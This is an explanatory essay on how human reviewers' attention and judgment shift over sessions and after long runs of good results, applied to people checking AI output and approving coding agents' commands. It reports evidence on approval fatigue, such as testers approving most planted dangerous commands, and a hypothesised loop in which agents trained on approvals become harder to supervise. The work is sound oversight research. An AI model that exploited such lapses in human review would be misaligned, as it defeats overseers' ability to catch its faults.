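Fatigue depends on how long a reviewer has been working, whereas anchors, memorable failures and attachment to one's own draft can distort even the first judgment of the day. The evidence that experts get worse over a session is weaker than commonly believed, partly because people use "fatigue" to mean three different things.

A reviewer who approves a flawed proof late in the afternoon might be affected by the vigilance decrement, decision fatigue or overload. The vigilance decrement is the decline in fault detection as time on a monitoring task grows. Decision fatigue is the idea that making choices is itself tiring, so after many choices people fall back on the easiest or safest option. Overload occurs when the material demands more than the reviewer can keep in mind. It can happen on the first item of the morning, and an easier item should relieve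 it.

### From radar screens to mammograms

*Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer* (Taylor-Phillips, Jenkinson and colleagues, 2024) traces the vigilance decrement to the Second World War, when radar operators began to miss submarines after about 30 minutes on watch and aircraft after about 45. Norman Mackworth then had Royal Air Force observers watch a clock hand for two hours and report whenever it jumped two positions instead of one. Their performance also dropped after half an hour, and Mackworth recommended limiting shifts to that length.

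Psychologists have since found the same decline in many laboratory tasks, but Taylor-Phillips and colleagues found only four earlier studies of real work. Detection fell among the wartime radar operators but not among 16 later operators. Airport screeners who could work for up to an hour found as many simulated threats as those who stopped after 20 minutes. The fourth study, of breast screening in Norway, found a small decline.

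One likely reason for the difference is that Mackworth's signals vanished at once, while a mammogram stays on screen until the radiologist decides. Most AI output stays on screen too. The closest match to the radar task is probably watching an AI agent's actions as they happen.

### Fewer rejections without lost ability

A reviewer who catches fewer faults late in a session may have become less willing to reject outputs (a higher criterion, c) without becoming worse at telling faulty outputs from sound ones (sensitivity, d′). If the reviewer goes from rejecting 80% of faulty outputs and 10% of sound ones to rejecting 70% and 5%, d′ barely changes, from 2.12 to 2.17, while c rises from 0.22 to 0.56.

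That can still do harm. If 20 of every 100 outputs are faulty, the reviewer now misses 6 faults instead of 4, and wrongly rejects 4 sound outputs instead of 8. If a wrong rejection counts as 1 unit of harm and a missed fault as 9, the total harm rises from 44 to 58.

In *Does it matter for the radiologists' performance*, Backmann, Larsen and colleagues (2021) found this pattern in 2.9 million readings of screening mammograms by 148 Norwegian radiologists. The table shows their estimates by position in a batch, which they defined as a run of readings without a 15-minute break. The last two columns are calculated from the two before them.

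| Position in the batch | Cancers flagged | Healthy women cleared | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10th | 88.6% | 94.8% | 2.83 | 0.21 |
| 60th | 87.7% | 95.2% | 2.82 | 0.25 |
| 150th | 85.9% | 95.9% | 2.82 | 0.33 |
| 300th | 82.4% | 96.8% | 2.78 | 0.46 |

As the radiologists worked through 300 readings, they flagged a smaller share of cancers, almost entirely because their criterion for flagging became stricter. Their median reading time also fell, from 35 seconds at the 10th position to 23 seconds at the 150th. Backmann and colleagues estimate that faster reading explains 17% of the fall in correctly flagged cancers.

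These figures include only cancers that at least one of the two radiologists reading each case flagged. If both became less likely to flag cases late in a batch, some cancers would be missing from the data, and the true decline would be steeper.

Taylor-Phillips and colleagues avoided this problem by also counting cancers found within three years after screening. Their data covered about 1.07 million women in England and 360 expert readers, each of whom decided when to take a break. The share of women that readers recalled for further tests fell from 4.66% at the start of a session to 3.24% at the 200th woman, and the time per case fell from 74 seconds to 55. The cancer detection rate did not change significantly. In one half of the original trial, two readers examined the same cases in opposite orders, and both recalled fewer women as they went on, so a difference between early and late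 patients can't explain the trend.

Taylor-Phillips and colleagues conclude that there was no vigilance decrement, but their estimate does not rule one out. The odds of detecting a cancer changed by a factor of 0.998 for every five women read (95% confidence interval 0.994 to 1.0008). Over 200 women, that compounds to a fall of about 8% in the odds, with an interval from a 21% fall to a 3% rise. A decline as small as the one in the Norwegian study is well within that interval. The two studies agree more clearly that readers raise fewer false alarms as a session goes on.

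Neither study shows that tiredness caused the shift. Readers may be getting used to the day's images, or coming to expect healthy women after seeing so many.

### Late in the shift

Most of these reading sessions lasted no more than a few hours, and a full working day may reduce sensitivity more. *Fatigue in radiology* (Taylor-Phillips and Stinton, 2019) reviews an experiment in which doctors looked for bone fractures before and after a day's work. Their accuracy fell from 0.885 to 0.852, measured by AUC, the chance that a reader finds a random image with a fracture more suspicious than a random image without one. A shift in the criterion alone would leave the AUC unchanged, so this looks like a loss of sensitivity, with d′ falling from roughly 1.7 to 1.5.

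*Retrospective Review of the Drop in Observer Detection Performance Over Time* describes an experiment in which 20 radiologists and 20 residents read 60 X-rays, half of which showed a fracture. Fractures are much rarer in ordinary work, where a mistake also has consequences for a patient.

Hospital records also show more errors late in shifts and overnight, though the differences are small in absolute terms. Taylor-Phillips and Stinton cite a study in which residents' major discrepancies, meaning serious disagreements with a later expert reading, rose from 1% to 2% in the last two hours of the shift. *Challenges of after-hours pediatric imaging* reports that radiologists' errors occurred on average nine hours into the shift and peaked between 10 and 12 hours. The rate of major discrepancies was 0.15% by day and 0.23% overnight for MRI scans and CT scans of blood vessels, and 0.13% and 0.14%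 for other scans. Night work also disrupts sleep, so these differences may have little to do with the number of images a radiologist has already read.

Some hospitals found no such effect. In *Reflections on training and management of junior radiologists*, senior staff corrected junior doctors' reports slightly less often at night than by day. But the night staff handled fewer reports, about 20 an hour compared with 26, and the hospital required 24 hours of rest before a night shift. *Discrepancies between Radiology Specialists and Residents in Fracture Detection from Musculoskeletal Radiographs* found no significant difference between day, evening and night shifts, but it covered only 1,006 X-rays, so it could easily have missed a difference of two or three percentage points.

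### The parole judges and their critics

The best-known evidence for decision fatigue comes from Israeli parole boards. In 2011, Shai Danziger, Jonathan Levav and Liora Avnaim-Pesso analysed 1,112 rulings by eight judges. The judges ruled in the prisoner's favour about 65% of the time at the start of a session and almost never by the end. After a food break, the rate returned to about 65%. The researchers suggested that tired judges chose the easy option of leaving things as they were.

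Keren Weinshall-Margel and John Shapard objected that the order of cases was not random. The boards tried to finish all the cases from one prison before a break, and prisoners without a lawyer usually came last. They succeeded 15% of the time, compared with 35% for those with one. If every early prisoner had a lawyer and every late one had none, the success rate would drop by 20 points even if the judges' behavior stayed the same. That is a large drop, but far smaller than a fall from 65% to nearly zero. Danziger and colleagues replied that the pattern persisted when they took lawyers into account.

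Andreas Glöckner's simulations in 2016 suggested that part of the decline in favourable rulings could come from judges planning around their breaks. Favourable rulings take longer, so a judge who wants a break soon may avoid starting a case that looks long. The last cases before the break would then be mostly quick refusals, even if the judge was not tired.

The theory behind decision fatigue has also lost support. *Decision fatigue among military primary care physicians* traces the concept to Roy Baumeister's model of ego depletion, in which self-control is a limited resource that people use up. A 2016 project tested for ego depletion in 2,141 people across 23 laboratories and found an average effect of 0.04 standard deviations. A 2021 project with 3,531 people across 36 laboratories found an effect of 0.06. Neither result differed significantly from zero. The laboratory tasks were short,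 however, so these results are stronger evidence against the theory than against the possibility that six hours of hard decisions wear people down.

Many field studies still report effects of fatigue. *An integrative review on unveiling the causes and effects of decision fatigue* covers 23 articles, including a study of 605,835 earnings forecasts in which financial analysts became less accurate as they issued more forecasts in a day. But analysts choose the order of their forecasts and may leave the companies they know least until last, which could also explain the decline. Doctors also prescribe more antibiotics later in the day, but their late patients may differ from their early ones.

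### Fresh and tired nurses taking the same calls

Andersson, Lindberg and colleagues (2025), in *No evidence for decision fatigue using large-scale field data from healthcare*, avoided the problem of case order. They studied a Swedish medical advice line where nurses rate how urgently each caller needs care, from 0 ("wait") to 4 ("immediately"). In the early afternoon, nurses finishing the morning shift, who had been working for 6.5 hours on average, took calls from the same queue as nurses starting the afternoon shift, who had been working for about half an hour. The researchers set their analysis plan before they saw the data.

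The researchers expected tired nurses to give higher urgency ratings, as the safe option, and to choose their usual rating more often. The full data set had 231,076 calls and 174 nurses, but the comparison of urgency ratings between shifts used only 9,648 calls. Tired nurses' ratings were 0.05 standard deviations higher (95% interval −0.002 to 0.102), or less than a tenth of a step on the scale. Their odds of choosing their usual rating were 1.07 times as high (0.94 to 1.20). Comparing calls before and after breaks gave small differences in the opposite direction.

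Andersson and colleagues report that the data were at least 22 times as likely if fatigue had no effect as under their fatigue hypothesis. That number depends heavily on the effect sizes they assumed. Their model treated shifts of ten steps as plausible on a scale that has only four, so a small effect would count as evidence against the fatigue hypothesis. By a rough calculation, if the model had assumed shifts of about 0.2 steps, the same urgency ratings would be about twice as likely with a fatigue effect as without one. The interval is a better guide, and it rules out any large rise in urgency ratings.

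Nurses in the study gave the highest urgency rating to 14.8% of calls around eight in the morning and 21.1% around midnight. People who call at midnight may well be sicker, so this difference alone does not establish decision fatigue.

Andersson and colleagues measured how the nurses' choices shifted but did not check whether each rating was right. If tired nurses had made more mistakes in both directions, the average rating could have stayed the same. For reviewers of AI output, the study is good evidence against a strong drift towards the safe verdict as they tire, but weaker evidence that they remain as accurate.

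### Time-on-task effects in labelling

Very few researchers have measured fatigue in people who judge AI output. The most direct figures come from Du (2025), *Intuitionistic Fuzzy Sets for Large Language Model Data Annotation*, in which 15 professional annotators compared pairs of AI answers. Du reports that quality fell by 0.08 per hour among those who just picked the better answer and by 0.03 per hour among those who used sliders to express support, opposition and doubt. These figures are hard to interpret because each group had only five people and Du doesn't explain how the decline was measured.

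Other projects have recorded only signs of fatigue. *Supporting Annotators with Affordances for Efficiently Labeling Conversational Data* (2024) reports that annotators began to show signs of tiring after an hour. In *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026), annotators compared 60 pairs of stories while the researchers logged their time. One fast annotator kept a steady pace throughout, which the researchers took as a reason to trust that person's ratings, though someone can also read carelessly at a steady pace.

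The largest data set on labelling shows hardly any decline in accuracy. *A Glimpse Far into the Future* (Hata, Krishna and colleagues, 2016) analysed about nine million annotations by crowd workers. Among those who completed at least 100 tasks, accuracy fell from 97.9% to 96.6% for describing images and from 88.4% to 87.5% for writing questions and answers about them. When workers checked other people's answers, the task closest to reviewing AI output, accuracy rose from 88.1% to 89.0%.

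The workers Hata and colleagues studied could stop whenever they liked, so the tired ones may have left. The study tracked accuracy over each worker's whole time on the project, which often spanned many separate sittings. If accuracy fell during each sitting and recovered by the next, the averages might not show it.

A recent study seems to show the opposite. Abdulmumin, Matloga and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora*, had three students label the sentiment of 3,565 tweets in Setswana, a language of southern Africa, over about ten weeks. Agreement fell from 0.92 in the first batch to 0.60 in the seventh, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The average run of identical labels also grew, from about 1.4 or 1.5 to between 1.7 and 1.9, which the researchers interpret as a sign that the students were working on autopilot.

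Runs of that length are weak evidence of autopilot. Putting the final mix of positive, negative and neutral labels in random order would give an average run of about 1.6. The students' speed didn't predict agreement either. The best predictor was how close together in time they had labelled a tweet. Agreement was 0.98 when all three labelled it within a minute of each other and 0.65 when the first and last labels were more than a day apart. Abdulmumin and colleagues blame scheduling, since the later batches coincided with tests and deadlines. Alternatively, students who labelled the same tweet within a minute may have been sitting together and comparing notes, in which case the early agreement was too high.

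### Overload and "AI brain fry"

Checking AI output can be harder work than doing the task alone. In *Feeling Easier, Working Harder* (2026), programmers had a higher workload when they read code with an AI assistant than without one. The proposed reason is that they had to understand the code and also compare the AI's account with their own. The extra workload was about the same for programmers who knew the language well, so expertise may not reduce it.

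In *When Help Hurts*, Fan, Liu and colleagues gave 60 participants three programming tasks with or without AI help. According to the CHI 2026 map's review of the paper, the AI lowered workload and improved correctness, but stress and fatigue grew from task to task, partly because of the burden of checking the AI's output.

In March 2026 this kind of strain got a popular name, "AI brain fry", from a survey of 1,488 full-time American workers by researchers at Boston Consulting Group and the University of California, Riverside. ITPro's *Concerns are mounting over the cognitive impact of AI* quotes their definition, "mental fatigue from excessive use or oversight of AI tools beyond one's cognitive capacity". Some respondents described a buzzing feeling, mental fog or headaches. Axios' *AI overuse could spark "brain fry," new research finds* (2026) reports that 14% of AI users said they had experienced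 brain fry at some point, and that people who oversaw several AI agents were among those most at risk. The share reporting brain fry was 26% in marketing and 18% in software development.

The survey measured reported strain, not missed errors. The Work Forward's *AI Brain Fry* reports 39% more major errors among people with brain fry, but that figure comes from the same survey, and nobody checked these workers' output. People who feel exhausted may remember their mistakes better, and a heavy workload could cause both the exhaustion and the mistakes. The question also covered any past experience, so the 14% doesn't show how many people are strained on a normal day.

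### Practice working against fatigue

Reviewers also learn as they work, which can hide or outweigh fatigue. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 people with at least basic Python skills supervise an AI coding agent through six short tasks, in two rounds of three. One task in each round had a silent defect, a fault that the automatic checks did not catch. For example, the agent's code for a customer's bill ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Rerunning the supplied example might not reveal the fault, but testing a charge with an equal refund would, because the balance should be zero.

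Participants fixed 10 of 36 silent defects in the first round and 18 of 35 in the second.

| Stage reached | First round (36 tasks) | Second round (35 tasks) |
|---|---|---|
| Made any check beyond the required one | 33 | 32 |
| Checked a risk specific to the task | 18 | 22 |
| Produced evidence of the defect | 15 | 20 |
| Recognised the defect | 11 | 19 |
| Fixed the defect | 10 | 18 |

Participants made extra checks equally often in both rounds, but in the second they aimed the checks better and understood the results better. Better aim explains only part of the gain. If participants had produced more evidence of defects but interpreted and acted on it no better than before, the share of defects fixed through these checks would have risen from 25% to about 34%. It actually rose to 49%. The improvements in recognising and fixing defects were also statistically clearer than those in the checks.

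The gain came from more than practice. Between rounds, Dissanayake and colleagues showed participants the results of their first three tasks, and one participant said that an unexpected failure had made them suspect a trap. The researchers did not measure fatigue from the tasks. Participants typically spent between six and eleven minutes on a task with a silent defect, so the six tasks probably took about an hour, which may be too short for much fatigue to develop. The study shows that reviewers can improve during a session, but not how long the improvement would last as they tired.

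Steady performance over a long session could therefore result from two opposite effects. If practice raises the share of faults caught by ten points and tiredness lowers it by ten, the reviewer seems unaffected by either. Staggering experienced graders' start times, like the Swedish nurses' overlapping shifts, could help separate the two. Fresh and tired graders would then judge the same AI outputs, some with planted faults, in the same hour. Since both groups would already know the task well, practice would be unlikely to hide a loss of sensitivity among the tired graders.

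## Weaker scrutiny after many good results

After a few hundred good outputs in a row, even a rested reviewer may look less closely at the next one. Such a run can have three separate effects. The reviewer may come to trust the system more and so check less. They may miss a larger share of faults because faults have become rare. They may also come to expect more, so that work that once seemed good no longer does.

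The table illustrates how each process might change the verdicts of a reviewer who at first catches 80% of faulty outputs and wrongly rejects 10% of sound ones.

| What happens to the reviewer | Faults caught | Sound outputs rejected | Sensitivity (d′) | Criterion (c) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 80% | 10% | 2.12 | 0.22 |
| Trust grows, and the reviewer approves half the outputs unread | 40% | 5% | 1.39 | 0.95 |
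| Faults are rare, and the reviewer wants stronger evidence of one | 63% | 4% | 2.12 | 0.72 |
| The expected standard rises | 92% | 24% | 2.12 | −0.35 |

Trust and the rarity of faults both lead reviewers to miss more faults, so counting misses can't show which is the cause. A rising standard leads reviewers to miss fewer faults, because they reject more outputs, both good and faulty.

### Trust in reliable automation

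Automation researchers define complacency as monitoring a system less closely than one should because it seems reliable. Raja Parasuraman, Robert Molloy and Indramani Singh ran the classic experiment in 1993. Volunteers in a simple flight simulation steered and managed fuel by hand while an automatic system monitored the gauges. They had to step in when the system missed a malfunction. The system's reliability stayed constant for some volunteers and switched between high and low every ten minutes for others. Volunteers caught 82% of the malfunctions the system missed when its reliability varied, but only 33% when it was constant.

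The result depended on volunteers having other work to do. When watching the gauges was their only task, they caught most misses whether or not the system's reliability varied. The constant-reliability group also included people whose system was consistently poor, so predictability may have mattered as much as a good record.

Fabrizio Dell'Acqua's *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* (2022) describes an experiment closer to expert review. He hired 181 professional recruiters to assess 44 CVs, and randomly varied whether they got AI recommendations and how good these were. Compared with recruiters who had the worse AI, those with the better AI spent less time and effort on the CVs, followed the recommendations more automatically, and judged the candidates less accurately. These effects came mainly from the more experienced recruiters.

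This is some of the best evidence that professionals relax when an AI system is good, and that they can lose more accuracy by relaxing than the better system adds. But Dell'Acqua compared recruiters who had different systems, so he did not isolate how one recruiter's behavior changes as good results accumulate. A recruiter might rely on a strong system from the first CV.

### Three good or bad suggestions at the start

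The largest test of early experience found no meaningful effect. In *Bias in the Loop* (2025, published in the *Harvard Data Science Review* in 2026), Beck, Eckman and colleagues had 2,784 American crowd workers check figures that an AI had supposedly extracted from companies' tables of greenhouse gas emissions. The researchers had chosen the figures themselves, so they controlled where the errors were. Each worker saw ten tables and marked each figure correct or incorrect. The first three figures were all correct for a random half of the workers and all wrong for the other half. Everyone then saw the same seven figures, four wrong and three correct.

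Workers who began with three correct figures did not accept more of the later errors, so the experiment gives no sign that early success made people complacent. Workers who began with three errors rejected slightly more correct figures, but Beck and colleagues think this may be chance. The experiment was large enough to take the null result seriously. If the share of errors that each worker accepted had a standard deviation of 30 percentage points, a study of this size would probably detect a difference of about three points.

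Beck and colleagues suggest that workers may have arrived with opinions of AI that three examples couldn't change, or may have judged every figure afresh. The study's design allows a third explanation, that workers who started with three errors may not have noticed them all. Workers apparently got no feedback, so they had to notice the errors to learn anything from them, and they judged only about two thirds of the later figures correctly.

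Any first impression would also have faded quickly. Suppose a worker starts by treating every possible error rate as equally likely. After three correct figures, the worker should expect the AI to be wrong 20% of the time, and after three wrong ones, 80%. The next seven figures contain four errors for both groups, so by the end the two estimates should be 42% and 67%. The experiment is strong evidence that three early results do not determine how crowd workers behave, but much weaker evidence about a reviewer who has just seen 300 good outputs. Beck and colleagues also cite an earlier experiment in which people relied on a system more, and made more errors, if they saw its strengths before its weaknesses.

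Workers' existing attitudes to AI mattered more. About 1,200 of them had completed a survey on AI a week earlier. Those with a more favourable view of AI accepted more of its errors and were less accurate, while sceptics caught more errors but also rejected more correct figures. This correlation held after adjusting for age, sex, ethnicity and time spent, but people who like AI may differ in other ways.

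Beck and colleagues also varied how much effort it took to disagree. Half the workers had to type in the right value whenever they marked a figure as wrong, which led them to mark fewer figures as wrong. They accepted more errors but also rejected fewer correct figures, so their accuracy was no lower (68%, compared with 66% for the others). A bonus for the most accurate tenth of workers made no meaningful difference.

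The workers did not need to be experts, and their limited expertise affected which errors they caught. They found 82% of errors such as swapped digits but only 31% of those that broke the reporting rules. Specialists would know the rules, but they might also have firmer opinions of the AI. Ten tables are also too few for workers to get into the habit of approving what they see.

### Missing faults because they are rare

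Even a reviewer who trusts nothing may miss more faults when there are few to find, a pattern known as the prevalence effect. In 2005, Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner asked volunteers to look for tools in cluttered pictures that resembled X-rayed luggage. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one, 16% when one picture in ten did, and 30% when one in a hundred did.

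In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) tested whether radiologists miss more cancers when cancer is rare. Over nine months, they slipped 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without into the normal workload of a hospital's 14 breast radiologists. Even with the added cases, only about 1% of the women in that workload had cancer. Later, six of the radiologists read the same 100 cases in a single session, where half the women had cancer. The radiologists missed 30% of these cancers in the clinic and 12% in the session. Seven of the 15 cancers missed in the clinic were found by all six radiologists in the session.

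The two settings differed in more than prevalence. The radiologists knew the session was a study, and no patient's treatment depended on it. Evans and colleagues argue that this should have made them less careful than in the clinic. The false alarm rate was 20% in the clinic and 27% in the session, and the criterion (c) was about 0.16 in the clinic and −0.28 in the session. Sensitivity (d′) was also lower in the clinic, at 1.4 compared with 1.8, but chance could explain that difference because there were only 50 cancers.

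*Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* says that airport screeners also show the low-prevalence effect and that it is difficult to reduce. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, the criterion for reporting one was 1.8 standard deviations higher on average, while sensitivity did not reliably change. Professionals shifted their criterion about as much as novices did.

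The figure of 1.8 is probably too high. Smaller studies reported larger shifts, which is a common sign that studies with weak results went unpublished. Caruso and colleagues could also get usable data for fewer than half of the eligible comparisons. The studies tested visual search, mostly for a target that people could recognise at a glance, and the size of the effect is unknown for a different task such as finding a false premise in a ten-page report.

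People who rarely find anything also stop looking sooner. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* describes experiments in which people looked at fewer objects in each image when targets were rare. A reviewer of AI output might similarly stop reading halfway down the page. The title of a 60-person study by Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) gives a different reason for missing rare targets: *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*.

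### Why a good reviewer would also miss more

A stricter criterion is partly the right response to rare faults. In signal detection theory, the criterion that minimises the average cost of mistakes is

best c = (1 / d′) × ln[((1 − p) / p) × (c_s / c_f)],

where p is the share of outputs that are faulty, and c_s and c_f are again the costs of rejecting a sound output and accepting a faulty one. Take a reviewer with a d′ of 2.12 and costs of 1 and 9. When 10% of outputs are faulty, the best c is 0, and the reviewer misses 14% of faults. When 1% are faulty, the best c is 1.13, and the reviewer misses 53%.

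Raising the criterion c when faults are rare lets more of them through but can lower the total cost of errors. If one of 100 outputs is faulty, keeping c at 0 would mean rejecting about 14 sound ones, for an average total cost of 15.6. Raising c to 1.13 cuts the cost to 6.2. The prevalence effect is therefore a bias only when the criterion moves further than the costs justify, and most experiments don't measure whether it does. Evans and colleagues think the response is usually sensible but may be harmful in cancer screening, where a miss does much more damage than a false alarm.

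### When people widen their idea of a fault

David Levari and colleagues found what looks like the opposite effect in 2018. They showed people dots ranging from purple to blue, one at a time, and asked whether each was blue. As the researchers reduced the share of blue dots, people began to call dots blue that they had earlier called purple. The effect persisted when the researchers warned people about it, and even when they paid people to resist it. Similarly, when threatening faces became rare, people began to see neutral faces as threatening, and when unethical research proposals became rare, they objected to more of the ambiguous ones.

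This could hide an improvement from someone tracking an AI system's progress. Suppose 10 of every 100 answers are clearly wrong and another 10 are borderline, and a reviewer flags all the wrong answers and 2 of the borderline ones. A better model then gives 1 clearly wrong answer and 10 borderline ones, and the reviewer flags the wrong answer and 6 of the borderline ones. The flagged share falls only from 12% to 7%, even though clear errors have fallen by 90%.

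Both results can hold because people learn how rare faults are in different ways. In Cox (2026), *The low-prevalence effect vs. prevalence induced concept change*, people searched for a letter T among Ls, with or without being told after each answer whether it was right. With this feedback, they missed more Ts when Ts were rare. Without it, they did not reliably miss more, but they did raise more false alarms. People who keep answering "no" and get feedback learn that they are usually right, and therefore that Ts are rare. Without feedback, they may suspect that they are overlooking Ts and start to accept weaker evidence.

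Lyu, Trueblood and Wolfe (2025), in *Effects of prevalence and feedback in the identification of blast cells*, repeated the comparison with 21 medical professionals, mostly laboratory technologists, and 25 novices. Participants judged whether pictures of blood cells showed blasts, abnormal cells that can be a sign of leukaemia. With feedback, both groups became stricter about calling a cell a blast when the share of blasts fell from 50% to 20%, though the professionals changed less than the novices. Without feedback, neither group's criterion changed reliably, so the professionals did not clearly show either Levari's result or the usual prevalence effect.

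People can also learn without feedback that faults are rare. Evans's radiologists got no immediate feedback on their cases, but they knew from experience that few women screened have cancer. Lyu and colleagues add that Levari's effect is most consistent for categories with no clear boundary, such as "blue" or "unethical".

The effect of many good results on reviewers of AI output may depend on whether they get feedback. A programmer who runs the tests after each change, and knows that few changes fail, resembles someone searching with feedback and will probably miss more of the rare bugs. A grader who judges whether answers are "misleading", and never finds out whether anyone was misled, is more likely to start applying the label to milder cases. Nobody seems to have tested this with experts reviewing AI output.

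### A rising standard

A reviewer's standard can also rise while what they count as a fault stays the same. Someone who reads excellent summaries every day may start to give a good one 6 out of 10 instead of the 7 they once gave. Diminishing sensitivity could add to this if each further improvement feels smaller than the last.

Suppose a system's answers improve from 7 to 8 on a fixed scale over a year, while the grader's standard also rises by a point. The grader gives the answers a 7 both times, so the system seems to have made no progress. The search-engine judges described earlier rated documents lower after seeing many good ones, which shows that standards can rise within a session. There is little evidence on how they change over months.

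As with order effects, a higher standard is a bias when the scale is meant to be absolute, for example when scores will be compared with last year's. Mixing some of last year's answers in with the new ones would show whether graders have become stricter. If graders who can't tell which answers are old give them 6 instead of the 7 they got last year, the standard has risen by about a point.

### Fewer faults get through, but each is harder to catch

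Fewer faults can reach users even when a reviewer misses a larger share of them. Suppose 10% of a system's outputs are faulty and the reviewer misses 20% of those. Then 2 in every 100 outputs reach users with a fault. If the system improves until only 1% of its outputs are faulty, and the reviewer now misses half of those, the number falls to 0.5 in every 100, a quarter of what it was.

Total harm can still rise if the remaining faults are on average more than four times as harmful as the old ones, which is plausible when developers remove the common, obvious errors first. It can also rise if people respond to the better system by using it for more than four times as much work.

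### When checking less is reasonable

A check is worth making when the harm it can be expected to prevent exceeds its cost:

p × h × L > k,

where p is the chance that the output is faulty, h is the share of faults that a check catches, L is the loss from accepting a fault, and k is the cost of the check. Suppose a check takes $5 of an expert's time and an accepted fault costs $100. With 10% of outputs faulty and 80% of faults caught, a check saves $8 on average and is worth making. With 1% faulty and half of them caught, it saves $0.50, and the expert should do something else. Someone who stops checking at that point isn't complacent.

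*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* similarly recommends relaxing approval requirements for AI agents as they prove reliable, and matching oversight to how risky and how reversible each action is.

The argument for checking less is weakest for rare, severe faults. If an accepted fault costs $10,000 instead of $100, a check on the better system saves $50, ten times its cost. Skipping the check would be justified only if the chance of a fault were below 0.1%. After n outputs without a fault, we can be about 95% confident that the fault rate is below 3/n, so establishing a rate below 0.1% would take about 3,000 clean outputs. If the record comes from a reviewer who misses half of all faults, it would take about 6,000 outputs with no fault found. A run of 50 good outputs is almost no evidence about a fault that occurs once in a thousand outputs.

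People are also worst at spotting these rare faults. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes a game in which players searched luggage for 78 kinds of illegal item. They found 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. An AI system might make ordinary errors quite often but delete the wrong database only once in a thousand tasks, so a reviewer who is alert to the ordinary errors could still miss the deletion.

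A good record also stops being good evidence when the system changes. Suppose a reviewer has cut back to checking one output in 20, and an update raises the fault rate from 1% to 10%. If a check catches 80% of faults, the reviewer will find the first fault after 250 outputs on average, and about 24 others will have got through by then. A reviewer who still checked every output would find the first fault after about 12. The same problem arises when the work changes, for example when a lawyer who has used the system for contracts starts using it for tax.

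### Approving an agent's requests

Coding agents, which write and run programs on a user's computer, produce very long runs of good results. Many ask for permission before they run a command, and most commands are harmless. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users of its coding agent, Claude Code, accepted 93% of these requests. It warns of "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that the figure was 97% by August 2026 and infers that many users approve requests by reflex.

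A high approval rate alone doesn't show that scrutiny has weakened. Suppose 2% of an agent's requests are dangerous. A careful user who refuses all of those and 1% of the harmless ones approves 97% of requests, but so does a careless user who refuses 14% of the dangerous requests and 2.8% of the harmless ones. The real users also rejected 39% of the plans that Claude Code proposed, so they had not stopped reading altogether. But people reject plans when they want something different, not only when the plans are unsafe, so the two rates aren't directly comparable.

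Anthropic also ran an experiment, which is better evidence. It hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused the command. An automated check blocked 89% of the same commands, so most were recognisable as dangerous. Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands shown early in a session and about 5% of those shown after 50 or more requests.

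Complacency could explain that decline, but so could the rarity of dangerous commands and the time spent on the task, and the testers who got through 50 requests may have been the ones who clicked fastest. The decline is also the smaller part of the problem, because testers approved about 83% of the dangerous commands early on, before a long run of harmless requests could have made them less careful. They were working in a test environment rather than on their own code, and may reasonably have thought that nothing was at stake. Anthropic published these results to explain why it was replacing most permission requests with the automated check, so it had an interest in the outcome.

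Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that the problem gets worse with use because supervising agents erodes the attention and skill that supervision requires. They also describe a possible feedback loop. If developers treat approvals as a sign of success and train on them, tired reviewers will reward confident, easily skimmed plans, and the next agent will be harder to supervise. The loop is a hypothesis, and much of this position paper's evidence on coding agents comes from developers' own accounts.

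Mitchell and colleagues consider the objection that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for the user to evaluate, while an agent acts, and its user has to follow a plan of many steps as it unfolds. This is a good reason to expect slower adaptation, but it doesn't show that people won't adapt.

They suggest watching for reviewers who disagree with the agent less over time, which could mean that the reviewers are giving in rather than that the agent is improving. But reviewers who stay equally careful will also disagree less with a better agent. If a reviewer always rejects 80% of faulty actions and 5% of sound ones, cutting the share of faulty actions from 10% to 1% lowers the rejection rate from 12.5% to about 6%. Checking whether the reviewer has changed as well requires actions whose faults are already known, such as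 planted ones.

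## Changes to the judging procedure that have been tested

Planted faults can reveal that a reviewer has become less careful, but a team would rather prevent the lapse. Researchers have tested several changes to the way people judge, mostly with crowd workers or students. Many of these changes make people reject more of the AI's answers, which helps only if most of the extra answers they reject are wrong.

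### Judging before seeing the AI's answer

Experts who label texts without seeing a model's output can't anchor on it. *WhoSaidIt* used this procedure because suggestions had shifted the labels of Choi's policy experts and Schroeder's crowd workers. One trained annotator per language labelled each text this way. A senior expert then checked a random sample of the labels and some of the cases where a language model disagreed, and changed a label only when the evidence was clear.

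The team did not compare this procedure with another, so the project doesn't show how much bias it prevents. The procedure can also put the model's score slightly above its true accuracy. Suppose 1,000 texts need a yes-or-no label. The annotator is wrong on 100 and the model on 200, and their mistakes are unrelated, so both are wrong on 20. Measured against the annotator's labels, the model scores 74%, although it is right on 80%. If an expert then settles every disagreement correctly, the model scores 82%, because the 20 shared mistakes, which only the random checks could find, stay in the labels and count as correct answers for the model.

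In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested judging before seeing an AI's suggestion in a study of 199 crowd workers. The workers looked at pictures of meals, picked out the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and chose a replacement. A simulated AI made suggestions and named the wrong ingredient in a quarter of cases. In some rounds, its suggestion and explanation appeared immediately. Other rounds used one of three designs meant to make people think: workers answered first and could then revise, waited 30 seconds for the suggestion, or had to click to see it.

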